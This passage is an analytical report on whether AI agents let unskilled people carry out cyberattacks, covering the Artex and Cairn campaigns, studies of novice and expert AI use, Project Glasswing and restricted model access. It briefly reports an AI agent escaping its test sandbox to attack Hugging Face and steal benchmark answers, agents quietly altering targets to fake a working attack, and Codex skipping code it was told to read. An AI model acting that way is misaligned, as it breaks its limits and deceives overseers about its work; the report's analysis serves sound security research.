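Neither campaign is evidence that beginners can use Artex. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, and the FBI says only that the attackers in the South Korean campaign wanted money. The FBI's remark about minimal expertise is a judgement about what the tool makes possible. It may well be right, but the alert describes no attacker who lacked expertise.

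On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to AI attack tools in general. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that campaigns had hit government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. The notice named no victims and, according to ThreatRoundup, gave no count of incidents. ThreatRoundup also points out that people still pick the targets and supervise the tools while they run.

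Security companies have seen the same tools in use. Moses writes that between 3 October and 5 November, Artex agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy systems, which record whatever attackers send them. The requests included the agents' working memory from live campaigns. Amazon traced the activity to several unconnected groups linked to China. One group stole access to AI models and used those models to look for more access to steal. Another used fake live video to try to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks. Moses concludes that such tools now sustain operations with several aims and little human intervention.

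CrowdStrike saw one group use Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. Google found that hackers had used Cairn during a break-in in the American aerospace sector. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) says that as recently as September, the company had described the more forward-looking attackers as beginning to move from simple prompting to agents.

The fullest public account of Cairn comes from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its report, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), covers Chinese-speaking attackers who used Cairn in August and September. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they gained access or took data at 10 of the at least 19 organisations they targeted, a success rate of about half at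 most. *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that human operators ran 25 separate operations and that Unit 42 could not match every one to a target. The choice of semiconductor firms, defence policy bodies and civil society groups also suggests that someone knew what information they wanted, which is a kind of expertise that Cairn doesn't provide.

People who have examined Artex think beginners could use it. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian says that even his grandmother could. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike points out that the original interface is in Mandarin, but other developers have since published translations. Meyers argues that the tools supply the ability, so "now you only need the intent to be successful". Both men are describing how to use the interface. The user must also get Artex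 running, connect a model and pay for it, and know what to do with a company's data afterwards.

### Skill, speed and scale

An attack's speed and scale don't show that the attacker lacked skill, because an expert with an AI agent also works faster and reaches more targets. Yet reports of AI attacks tend to treat low skill, high speed and large scale as one development.

| Case | The attackers | What the case mainly shows |
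|---|---|---|
| OALABS logs: at least 14 companies breached | One man who gave vague instructions and made basic mistakes | Low skill |
| 600 firewalls breached | Unsophisticated, in Amazon's judgement; abandoned well-defended targets | Low skill, offset by scale |
| French-speaking hacktivist: inside at least 14 of 42 targets | One person of unknown training | One person doing a team's work |
| Hunan espionage group: about 50 targets | Included two computing students, one a former security intern | Scale, with research that ran unattended |
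| ConnectWise: attempts on more than 2,250 customers | State-backed, according to Microsoft | Scale |
| Artex campaign: over 200 organisations targeted in 11 days | One group | Speed and scale |
| Cairn: access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations | Chinese-speaking operators of unknown training | Automation |

Only the first two cases are direct evidence about unskilled attackers, and both involved models from early 2026 or before. The evidence for speed is much stronger. Anthropic describes one ShinyHunters affiliate who went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop reported that Unit 42 was investigating an attacker who had exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company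 in less than 10 hours.

Attackers' methods have changed little. Unit 42 concludes that AI makes attacks faster and more efficient without significantly changing how attackers get in, and Meyers likewise sees no new types of vulnerability. Anthropic agrees that its cases involved familiar ways in, such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Even the hacktivist's WordPress flaw, though new, was of a known kind. This is fairly good news for defenders, who know how to stop these methods. It also helps novices, because a model's training data will include many descriptions of them.

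A novice who can't stay hidden in a network for a month may not have to if an AI agent finishes the job overnight. The FBI and Google both say that these tools generate a lot of suspicious activity, which an expert intruder would avoid. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that this might make the attacks easier to detect, but that a thief may only need to take something valuable before the defenders respond. A spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's email for a year still has to avoid notice, which is why the Russian group in Anthropic's report put so much effort into rebuilding its software.

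### How attacks get into the record

Nearly all the detailed records exist because an attacker made a mistake. OALABS has its logs because the man kept them on somebody else's server. IT Brew reports that Unit 42, in a case it published in July 2026, read another attacker's instructions to his models after his own agent accidentally exposed his home directory to the internet. Amazon's evidence comes from agents that contacted its decoys. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a report by the cloud security company Wiz, reconstructs one attack from both sides, partly from the operator's leaked logs. Careful attackers seldom appear in such records, so people who hack with AI probably look clumsier in them than they are.

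A company also can't report attacks it doesn't see. Anthropic sees only attackers who use Claude, and it says it published its most notable cases, which are not typical misuse. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware leaves no record with any model provider, and is discovered only if a victim notices the attack or a decoy system records it.

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against attacks, which have a reason to stress the danger. McCarthy and Ramati write of "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents during November. The growth may be real, but investigators may also have recognised more agent activity because Wiz had published its telltale signs a month earlier. Wiz is part of Google, so their findings are not fully independent. But commercial interest doesn't explain everything the vendors say, since Unit 42 and CrowdStrike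 would have little to gain from stating that the methods are old and that defenders already know how to stop them.

People can also easily credit AI with attacks it had no part in. The FBI's November alert coincided with a run of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the outages to Artex. In the same week, an unknown group infected about 178 major websites in less than a day through a service they all used, apparently without AI. Attackers could already reach many targets quickly by compromising the right supplier, so some of the attacks that agents carried out in 2026 would probably have happened without them. We can't tell how many, because no record of real attacks has a comparison group.

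We can't tell from published cases what share of beginners succeed, because a beginner who gives an agent a target, fails and gives up leaves no victim and usually no report. Cisco's research group Talos, which has examined prompt logs that attackers left behind, did see novices create malicious tools, but with limited success.

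## What does the user still have to know?

AI could narrow or widen the gap between novices and experts. Under the narrowing hypothesis, a model gives everyone much the same knowledge, so a user's own training should matter less as models improve. Under the multiplying hypothesis, a model amplifies the skill its user already has. Everyone improves, but experts pull further ahead because they ask for better things and catch more mistakes.

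The same facts can support both. Suppose that without AI a novice finds one software flaw a year and an expert finds 20.

| | Novice | Expert | Expert's lead as a ratio | Expert's lead as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| AI narrows the gap | 15 | 25 | 1.7 | 10 |
| AI multiplies everyone's output by four | 4 | 80 | 20 | 76 |
| AI helps novices more in proportion | 8 | 80 | 10 | 72 |

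By the last row, the novice's output has grown eightfold and the expert's only fourfold, but the expert's lead has grown from 19 flaws to 72.

The choice of task can also affect whether novices or experts gain more from a model. An expert who already completes a fixed exercise nine times in ten has little room to improve, so novices are likely to gain more on it. Open-ended work, such as finding flaws or stealing money, doesn't limit experts' gains in this way.

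### Evidence from ordinary work

Most early studies suggested that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experienced workers. AI Native Landscape summarises research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on 5,172 customer support workers. Those with less than two months' experience became 34% more productive with an AI tool, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The tool passed on to beginners what the best workers already knew.

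*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reviews similar results for programmers. People with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished a set task 55.8% faster, and less experienced programmers gained more. In a trial with 4,867 developers at three large companies, productivity rose by 26% on average, but senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. In another trial, AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%, although they believed it had made them faster.

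*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in Science, estimated that AI had raised programmers' output of code shared online by 3.6%, but found no significant benefit for people early in their careers, even though less experienced programmers used AI more. They used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced programmers, according to the press release *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*.

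The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. The Copilot trial gave everyone the same task, while the Science study counted whatever people chose to contribute, and experienced developers used AI to move into new kinds of software. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the trial with 4,867 developers took place in ordinary companies and juniors still benefited more. Most of this evidence also comes from assistants that suggested code rather than agents that do the whole job.

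For agents, the largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A Claude model read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task. By this standard, an accountant who has never used a programming language can be an expert if they tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and notice the case the program gets wrong.

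Novices reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as a passing test, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A reasonable grasp of the subject therefore brought most of the benefit, and mastery added little. Training in software mattered less, since people in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other occupations in about 26%. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

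The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of expertise. Claude rated users partly on what they asked it to verify, and someone who asks for tests is more likely to finish with a passing test. By a looser measure, novices at least partly succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for intermediate or better users. The study also has no comparison group without AI. Few accountants could have written the program by themselves, so AI may have greatly narrowed the gap in programming without changing the gap in subject knowledge.

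Practice with the model seems to help as well. In its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 to 4 points once the researchers controlled for differences such as the task. These users handed over less of the work and went back and forth with Claude more. Practice may explain their higher success rate, but people who got poor results may have left before six months, and early adopters tend to differ from later users.

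### The same tools in attackers' hands

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs that attackers had left behind, and concluded that existing skill largely determined what people achieved with AI. One novice, whose questions showed little understanding of programming, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic until they stop working. The model built a basic version anyway, and the attacker seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could have sent the traffic. But then the tool needed repairs, and the model began to object to what the tool was for. The novice couldn't make the repairs alone and had to argue with the model over each one.

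Another apparent novice hoped to earn rewards by reporting security flaws to companies. They asked the model for critical flaws of every kind at once and urged it to be creative, but never suggested where to look. Talos expects reports produced this way to be worth little, and doubts that the people who submit them could answer questions about them.

An experienced bug hunter got very different results from the same kind of work. The bug hunter's instructions listed which systems the model could test, what each class of flaw would pay and what evidence to keep, and the model produced more than 40 catalogued findings. The most capable attackers built Hephaestus, a system that divides a break-in among more than a dozen specialised agents and runs without a human operator, from first examining a target to securing lasting access. They used it to compromise several victims, mainly in Southeast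 Asia.

The bulk-email operator in Talos's study resembles Anthropic's accountant. He knew a great deal about sending mass email but fairly little about programming, and some of his instructions were little more than "u do it". The model built and ran a system meant to hold tens of millions of contact records. When a report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, he knew this was too good to be true and told the model to investigate, whereas a beginner might have been delighted. But even he couldn't get everything working, and a fault that made email providers distrust his messages lasted throughout the recorded period.

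Talos judged attackers' skill and success from the same logs, so an attacker who got good results may look more skilled than he was. Talos also doesn't report how many novices it studied or what share of them succeeded. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the logs by accident, so careful attackers are probably missing from this sample too.

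*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), by researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde, uses a much broader sample. The researchers searched a database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and gathered 97,895 discussions that might concern AI, all begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 discussions.

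Research on cybercrime forums concludes that AI coding tools mostly help people who can already program and have done little to bring in beginners. One reason is that much cybercrime never required much technical skill. Beginners can get ready-made scripts, which they found more useful than asking a model for new code. Several forum members complained that a person who can't program doesn't know which part of the code has broken, and so can't ask the model to fix it.

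From January 2026, Claude became widely used on the cybercrime forums, mostly for ordinary programming. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI. Others announced a finished program, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the researchers tell industry "don't panic yet". They see a more urgent problem in companies adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill.

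Forums that anyone can join reveal little about closed groups, and people who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible trade in tools and services. Something like that trade developed around Artex soon after their data ended. Artex is a ready-made tool, the kind beginners already preferred, so beginners may come to use AI through such tools without ever learning to direct a model well.

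### How experts write goals

Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company's engineers directed Codex to look for flaws in widely used open-source software, in a joint project with OpenAI. The /goal feature gives Codex an objective and lets it work until it meets a stated condition.

The engineers usually have Codex draft the goal from a *threat model*, a description of what an attacker could realistically do and which flaws would count. They then ask it how a model could satisfy the goal's wording without doing the work, and have it close those loopholes. They describe the result they want in detail but say almost nothing about the method, because prescribing one stops Codex from finding a better one.

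The user still has to judge how much detail to include when describing the result they want. When the engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known flaw and asked for similar ones, it found nothing. When they described the type of flaw in a single sentence, it found many, and they reported nine. But just asking for bugs in a given program was among the worst goals they saw. Codex couldn't determine when the task was complete, and kept finding flaws of no practical importance.

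They also give each agent only one result to aim for. In zlib, a program for compressing data, Codex kept returning to the same part of the code. When the engineers told it to cover everything, it pursued coverage and neglected the flaws. They got much better results when they had Codex pick the five most promising parts, assigned each to a separate agent, and let one more agent search anywhere in the code.

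This advice differs sharply from what worked about a year earlier. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites a study of 19 people using the coding tool Cursor, in which those who delegated a whole task did worse than those who split it into smaller ones. Splitting tasks is still useful, but Codex can now do much of it. Some of an expert's skill at directing models therefore goes out of date quickly, which gives beginners a chance to catch up.

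Trail of Bits believes the method still depends on an expert who knows where to look and can tell whether a finding is worth reporting. One of its engineers, Kevin Valerio, built the system that found every flaw the company reported in the programming language Rust, and Rust's maintainers assumed a whole team was behind it. His case fits the multiplying hypothesis well, but it doesn't show what a novice would have achieved with the finished system.

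Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that a novice might be able to do quite a lot, since the model wrote working exploits when given the kind of bare goal that failed with Codex. But Anthropic's setup already supplied much of what Trail of Bits puts into a goal, so the user had less to add.

PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, reports that the developer Winfunc has been removing detailed instructions from its own flaw-finding system because newer models can do the reasoning without them. Winfunc used open-weight models to find six flaws in NGINX, a common web server. In PentesterLab's view, the threat model, the choice of where to look and the evidence to demand still matter. PentesterLab and Trail of Bits both sell human expertise, so they have some interest in it remaining necessary, but their examples are specific enough to take seriously.

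### What remains with the person

**Choosing a worthwhile goal.** Models are taking over a good part of this work. Codex can pick the promising parts of a program, and in the OALABS logs, Claude ranked companies for the attacker by how much ransom they were likely to pay. The user still has to know what they want and whether a result would matter to anyone. Valerio, for example, started his search from flaws that Rust's maintainers had already marked as critical, so he had good reason to think they would care about similar ones.

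The user still has to tell good output from bad, although models are taking over some of the checking. In Valerio's system, for example, a second model filters out false findings. Novices still struggle with errors that don't show in the result, and using an agent may make it harder to learn to spot them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot that couldn't edit their code. The agent helped students finish the first task, but those who used it understood their code less well and were no better prepared to extend it without the agent. Students who pasted in prompts or accepted every change automatically tended to understand less. A person who always has an agent may never need to extend code without one, unless the agent gets stuck or refuses to continue.

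In legitimate software projects, other people often catch a novice's mistakes. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) found that this creates extra work for the people who run a project. A criminal working alone has no reviewer. In biology, a novice's checking can even make the results worse, since models alone often outscored the novices using them.

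Better models don't clearly reduce the need to set limits, because they also find more ways around them. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent being tested escaped its sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the benchmark it was supposed to solve. PentesterLab warns that an agent asked to prove that an attack works may quietly change the target's settings to make it succeed. A novice might believe the proof and then fail against the real target. PentesterLab advises enforcing the conditions outside the prompt and repeating every successful attack from the proper starting point, which the user has to know. Trail of Bits built a tool that records which lines of code Codex has read, because Codex tended to skip some even when told to read everything.

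**Staying hidden.** Agents can do some of the technical work of avoiding detection, as when a Russian group had them rebuild its malware until security products missed it. But they don't stop users from being careless. The OALABS attacker gave an agent his CV, and even the skilled people in Talos's study left their logs exposed. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that attackers have also left prompts inside their malware. A model could probably warn its user about most of these mistakes, but a novice has to know enough to ask. On the forums, making automated accounts look human still takes substantial manual effort, even with AI to vary what they write.

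Agents have also begun to turn access to a victim's systems into money, with mixed results. In the JadePuffer attack, one person used agents for most of a ransomware operation, in which an attacker locks a victim's data and demands payment to release it. The agents wrote the attack code, stole data and negotiated with the victim. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Axios that somebody with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" might be able to do the same. But Aaron Walton of the security company Expel pointed out that the model may have invented the bitcoin address, and that the attack had left the data unrecoverable. A victim who paid would have got nothing back, and the attacker might never have received the money. These mistakes matter much less to someone who only wants to cause damage.

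AI may make it harder to earn money from technical skill. Forum members reported falling prices for software work in 2026, and some fraudsters were supplementing their income with low-paid manual jobs. If a model lets everyone write the same program, the program is worth less, and people who can find customers or victims have the advantage.

Better models help least with physical work. The novices in the Active Site trial had trouble with hands-on laboratory work, and automated laboratories still need people to build and stock them. Online fraud also involves physical work. Hughes and colleagues saw more discussion in 2026 of phone farms, large sets of real mobile phones that fraudsters use to get around platforms' per-device limits. An agent can operate the accounts, but somebody has to buy the phones, plug them in and replace the ones that break.

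## Who gains access to useful abilities, and who does not?

People with honest aims can make up for missing expertise by showing their results to an expert, which a criminal working alone can't easily do. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old in south-west England with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1966. ChatGPT produced the proof, and other people did most of the work of judging it.

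### Work outside one's training

The problem concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides evenly into another. Each set has a score, the sum of 1 ÷ (*a* × ln *a*) over every number *a* in it. Erdős guessed that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the numbers in the set get larger. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman had proved a related conjecture for his doctorate, then tried this one and got stuck.

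Price knew none of this. In a copy of his chat, posted under pr337h4m's online discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, he told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet, pasted in the problem, asked for a full proof or disproof and added that it might need creative steps. The model worked for 80 minutes. Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman found the raw proof so poor that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened the proof.

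A computer also checked the proof. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that Barreto used a start-up's software to translate it into Lean, a language in which a program can verify each step. That settled whether the proof was correct, regardless of how well Price understood it. But Lean could handle only a limited range of mathematics at the time, so most amateurs with a plausible proof would still have needed a mathematician to check it. Referees were already struggling with the number of AI-written papers.

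One success is weak evidence of how often this works. Price and Barreto had been giving ChatGPT open Erdős problems since late 2025, and the accounts of their work don't include the number of failed attempts. Tao also suspects that the problem was easier than it looked, because everyone who had tried it began with the same slightly wrong move.

Benjamin Grayzel, a master's student in computer science, heard about such amateurs and wanted to test their claims. He used Gemini 3 Pro to find the first complete solution to another Erdős problem, number 659, according to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026). He was less of an outsider than Price, since computer scientists learn a fair amount of mathematics.

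The non-programmer who built the school-trip app could do much of the checking herself because she knew what the app was for and could see when it went wrong, whereas Price had no comparable way to judge a proof.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic chose which organisations would first get access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners and commits Anthropic to providing up to $100 million in free use of the model.

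In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Flaws could now be found faster than people could check them, report them and write the repairs, or *patches*. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which publish their code and often depend on volunteers, and knew of patches for 75. Some maintainers of these projects asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of patches was low partly because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

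The later totals are much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its open-source scanning found another 5,500 up to October. More than 33,000 of them were serious. Anthropic got these numbers from a survey of some of its partners, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The survey figure counts flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already objected to the first report because Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details.

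Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the May figures for reports and patches.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
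| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and warns that they may include false alarms, which would need no patch.

The security company VulnCheck thinks Glasswing does more for Anthropic's reputation than for maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites only 217 fixes, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, although the dashboard reports 629. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither figure covers what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

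VulnCheck's stronger evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Anthropic now offers open-source projects a scanner whose findings they have to check themselves. Of 34 published reports to curl, its maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Security firms working for Anthropic had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a bug as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The firms can therefore confirm most of a model's findings even if those findings waste a lot of volunteers' time.

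VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders had found and repaired the flaws first, as the project intended.

### Organisations without security staff

Small organisations benefit from this mostly indirectly. A dentist's office writes no software, so it has no use for a model that scans source code, but it benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows and the office's computers install the update. Anthropic chose partners partly for this indirect benefit. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

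Security updates only protect organisations that install them, and Tech Policy Press' *Project Kaleidoscope* argues that monthly patching is unrealistic for small dental practices, food banks, public schools and rural water utilities. Attackers can now turn a published patch into an exploit within hours, so a surge of patches protects organisations that update quickly but could leave slow ones worse off.

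Giving these organisations the model might not help much either. In *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (Axios, 2026), experts say that state and local governments would probably lack the people and money to fix all the flaws the model found. Many don't have a full list of their own equipment. *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (Axios, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that at least one in five incidents the year before hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability, so being better at finding flaws would not directly have stopped the rest. Experts in the article recommend basic measures, such as limiting who can reach which data.

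These organisations mostly lack somebody to do the work. Geller (2026) reports in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* that DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer initiative, is seeking grants to pay security companies to protect these systems. Its founder thinks the federal government will eventually have to step in.

### Price, hardware, connection and language

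Once a model supplies the skill to write an exploit or a proof, the cost of computing power starts to matter to people who could never have written one themselves. Price and Barreto began with a free version of ChatGPT, and Price solved his problem on a Pro subscription that an AI researcher had given him.

Once their free credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. At those rates, a run that used the full 100 million tokens AISI allows in its tests would cost at least $2,500 before any discount. That is a minor expense for a bank but a significant one for a volunteer maintainer. Prices for a given ability can fall fast, though. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost $168.

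Open-weight models are free to download, but running a large one requires a powerful machine. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, roughly 30 times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Users can rent a suitable machine or pay a hosting service, but both options require money and a decent internet connection. Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security told Communications of the ACM that internet access and digital literacy are still scarce in poorer regions, and that for some would-be hackers there, this matters more than any help from AI. The same must be true of people there who want to use AI for legitimate purposes.

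It is harder to say how much language holds people back. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, lists models built for particular regions, including SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, UlizaLlama in Africa and Latam-GPT in Latin America. National independence is part of the motive, so these projects don't prove that the leading models work badly in local languages. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says that countries outside the West often find closed models costlier and harder to adapt to what they need, but doesn't measure the difference. The person who made the school-trip app worked entirely in Romanian, which is encouraging for Romanian but is weak evidence about languages with far less text online.

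### From skill to permission

Developers may refuse access even to a person with money, a connection and fluent English. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted users a week later. In June, Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public, but it passed some security and biology requests to an older model. In an October test of Claude Opus 5.5 that varied only the account's permissions, safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary accounts, 46 for the lowest tier of vetted accounts and none for the tier above.

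Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that an advantage in security, which used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models. On this view, permission is replacing skill as the barrier. Anyone with time and aptitude could learn to hack without asking a company, and no company could take the knowledge back. But skill was a poor test of intentions, since it admitted talented criminals and kept out honest beginners. A company that vets its users can at least try to keep out the criminals and admit the beginners.

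Anthropic argues for restriction because in May, it says, no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. A general release would have made it much easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software, while a restricted release gave the most important defenders a head start. RUSI also considers it reasonable to vet users and control the conditions of use.

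The critics' most practical objection is that restricting access also shuts out defenders. Leicht notes in *Cut Off* that the first partners were mostly American corporations. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that attackers can get capable models elsewhere, so the limits mainly hurt defenders who were not selected. Anthropic has since widened access, and individual researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply for the lowest tier, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards*.

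RUSI is more concerned with accountability. It asks who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public and what a rejected applicant can do. Users can also lose access suddenly. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended both models for all customers because it had no other easy way to comply. Mythos 5 was back in use by August, but a hospital in France had learned that its defences could depend on a US government order.

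The Stimson Center fears that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and draws money away from making systems harder to attack. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but expects any such barrier to fail soon, citing an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. This prediction was correct. Within six months of Mythos 5's release, AISI found that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

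A short delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it. Mozilla did, but open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, have thousands of reports between them and too few people to handle them. Restricting the next model for longer would not by itself fix that shortage. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. Projects can use the credits to draft patches, but not to pay maintainers to review them.

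Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which announced the credits, also describes a compromise between open and restricted release. Security companies build Mythos 5 into their products, and customers receive suggested patches or alerts but cannot prompt the model. This could reach a small hospital that already pays for such a product, but it would not help someone like Price, who needed to use a general model on a problem its developer had never planned for.

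## Does a larger pool of capable users raise the risk of catastrophe?

Some of the people who become able to get expert work out of a model will want to do harm with it. The argument that this could end in catastrophe is that most people who want to cause great harm lack the skill, and few skilled people have the motive. If AI supplies the skill, the argument goes, more people can attempt an attack, and more attacks succeed.

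The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), before chatbots were widely used. He imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which has kept individuals from building them. In his imagined world, Bostrom thinks, hundreds of people would each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He leaves open whether research will ever produce a technology as destructive and easy to use as this, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it won't.

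In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the argument to AI. He writes that someone who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful biologist with a doctorate, a stable life and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but can't do much more than carry out a shooting. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the biologist's ability.

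### Ten attackers or five hundred

Suppose 10,000 people want to commit mass murder. If 0.1% of them have the ability, there are 10 potential attackers. If AI raises that share to 5%, there are 500. Expected deaths equal the number of attackers times the chance that an attack succeeds times the deaths per successful attack. These figures are invented, but varying them shows which assumption matters most.

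| Assumptions | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10 attackers, 1% chance of success, 100 deaths per success | 10 |
| 500 attackers, otherwise the same | 500 |
| 500 attackers, but the 490 newcomers succeed a tenth as often | 59 |
| As above, and only a tenth of the newcomers try | 15 |
| 500 attackers, 1% chance of success, 1 million deaths per success | 5 million |

Accounting for two fairly modest doubts about the newcomers removes nearly all of the fiftyfold increase. The harm per attack has a much larger effect, because it can range from a few deaths in a shooting to millions in a pandemic.

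When a single successful attack would kill a million people, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is more informative than the average success rate.

| Chance that each attacker succeeds | At least one success, 10 attackers | At least one success, 500 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 99% |

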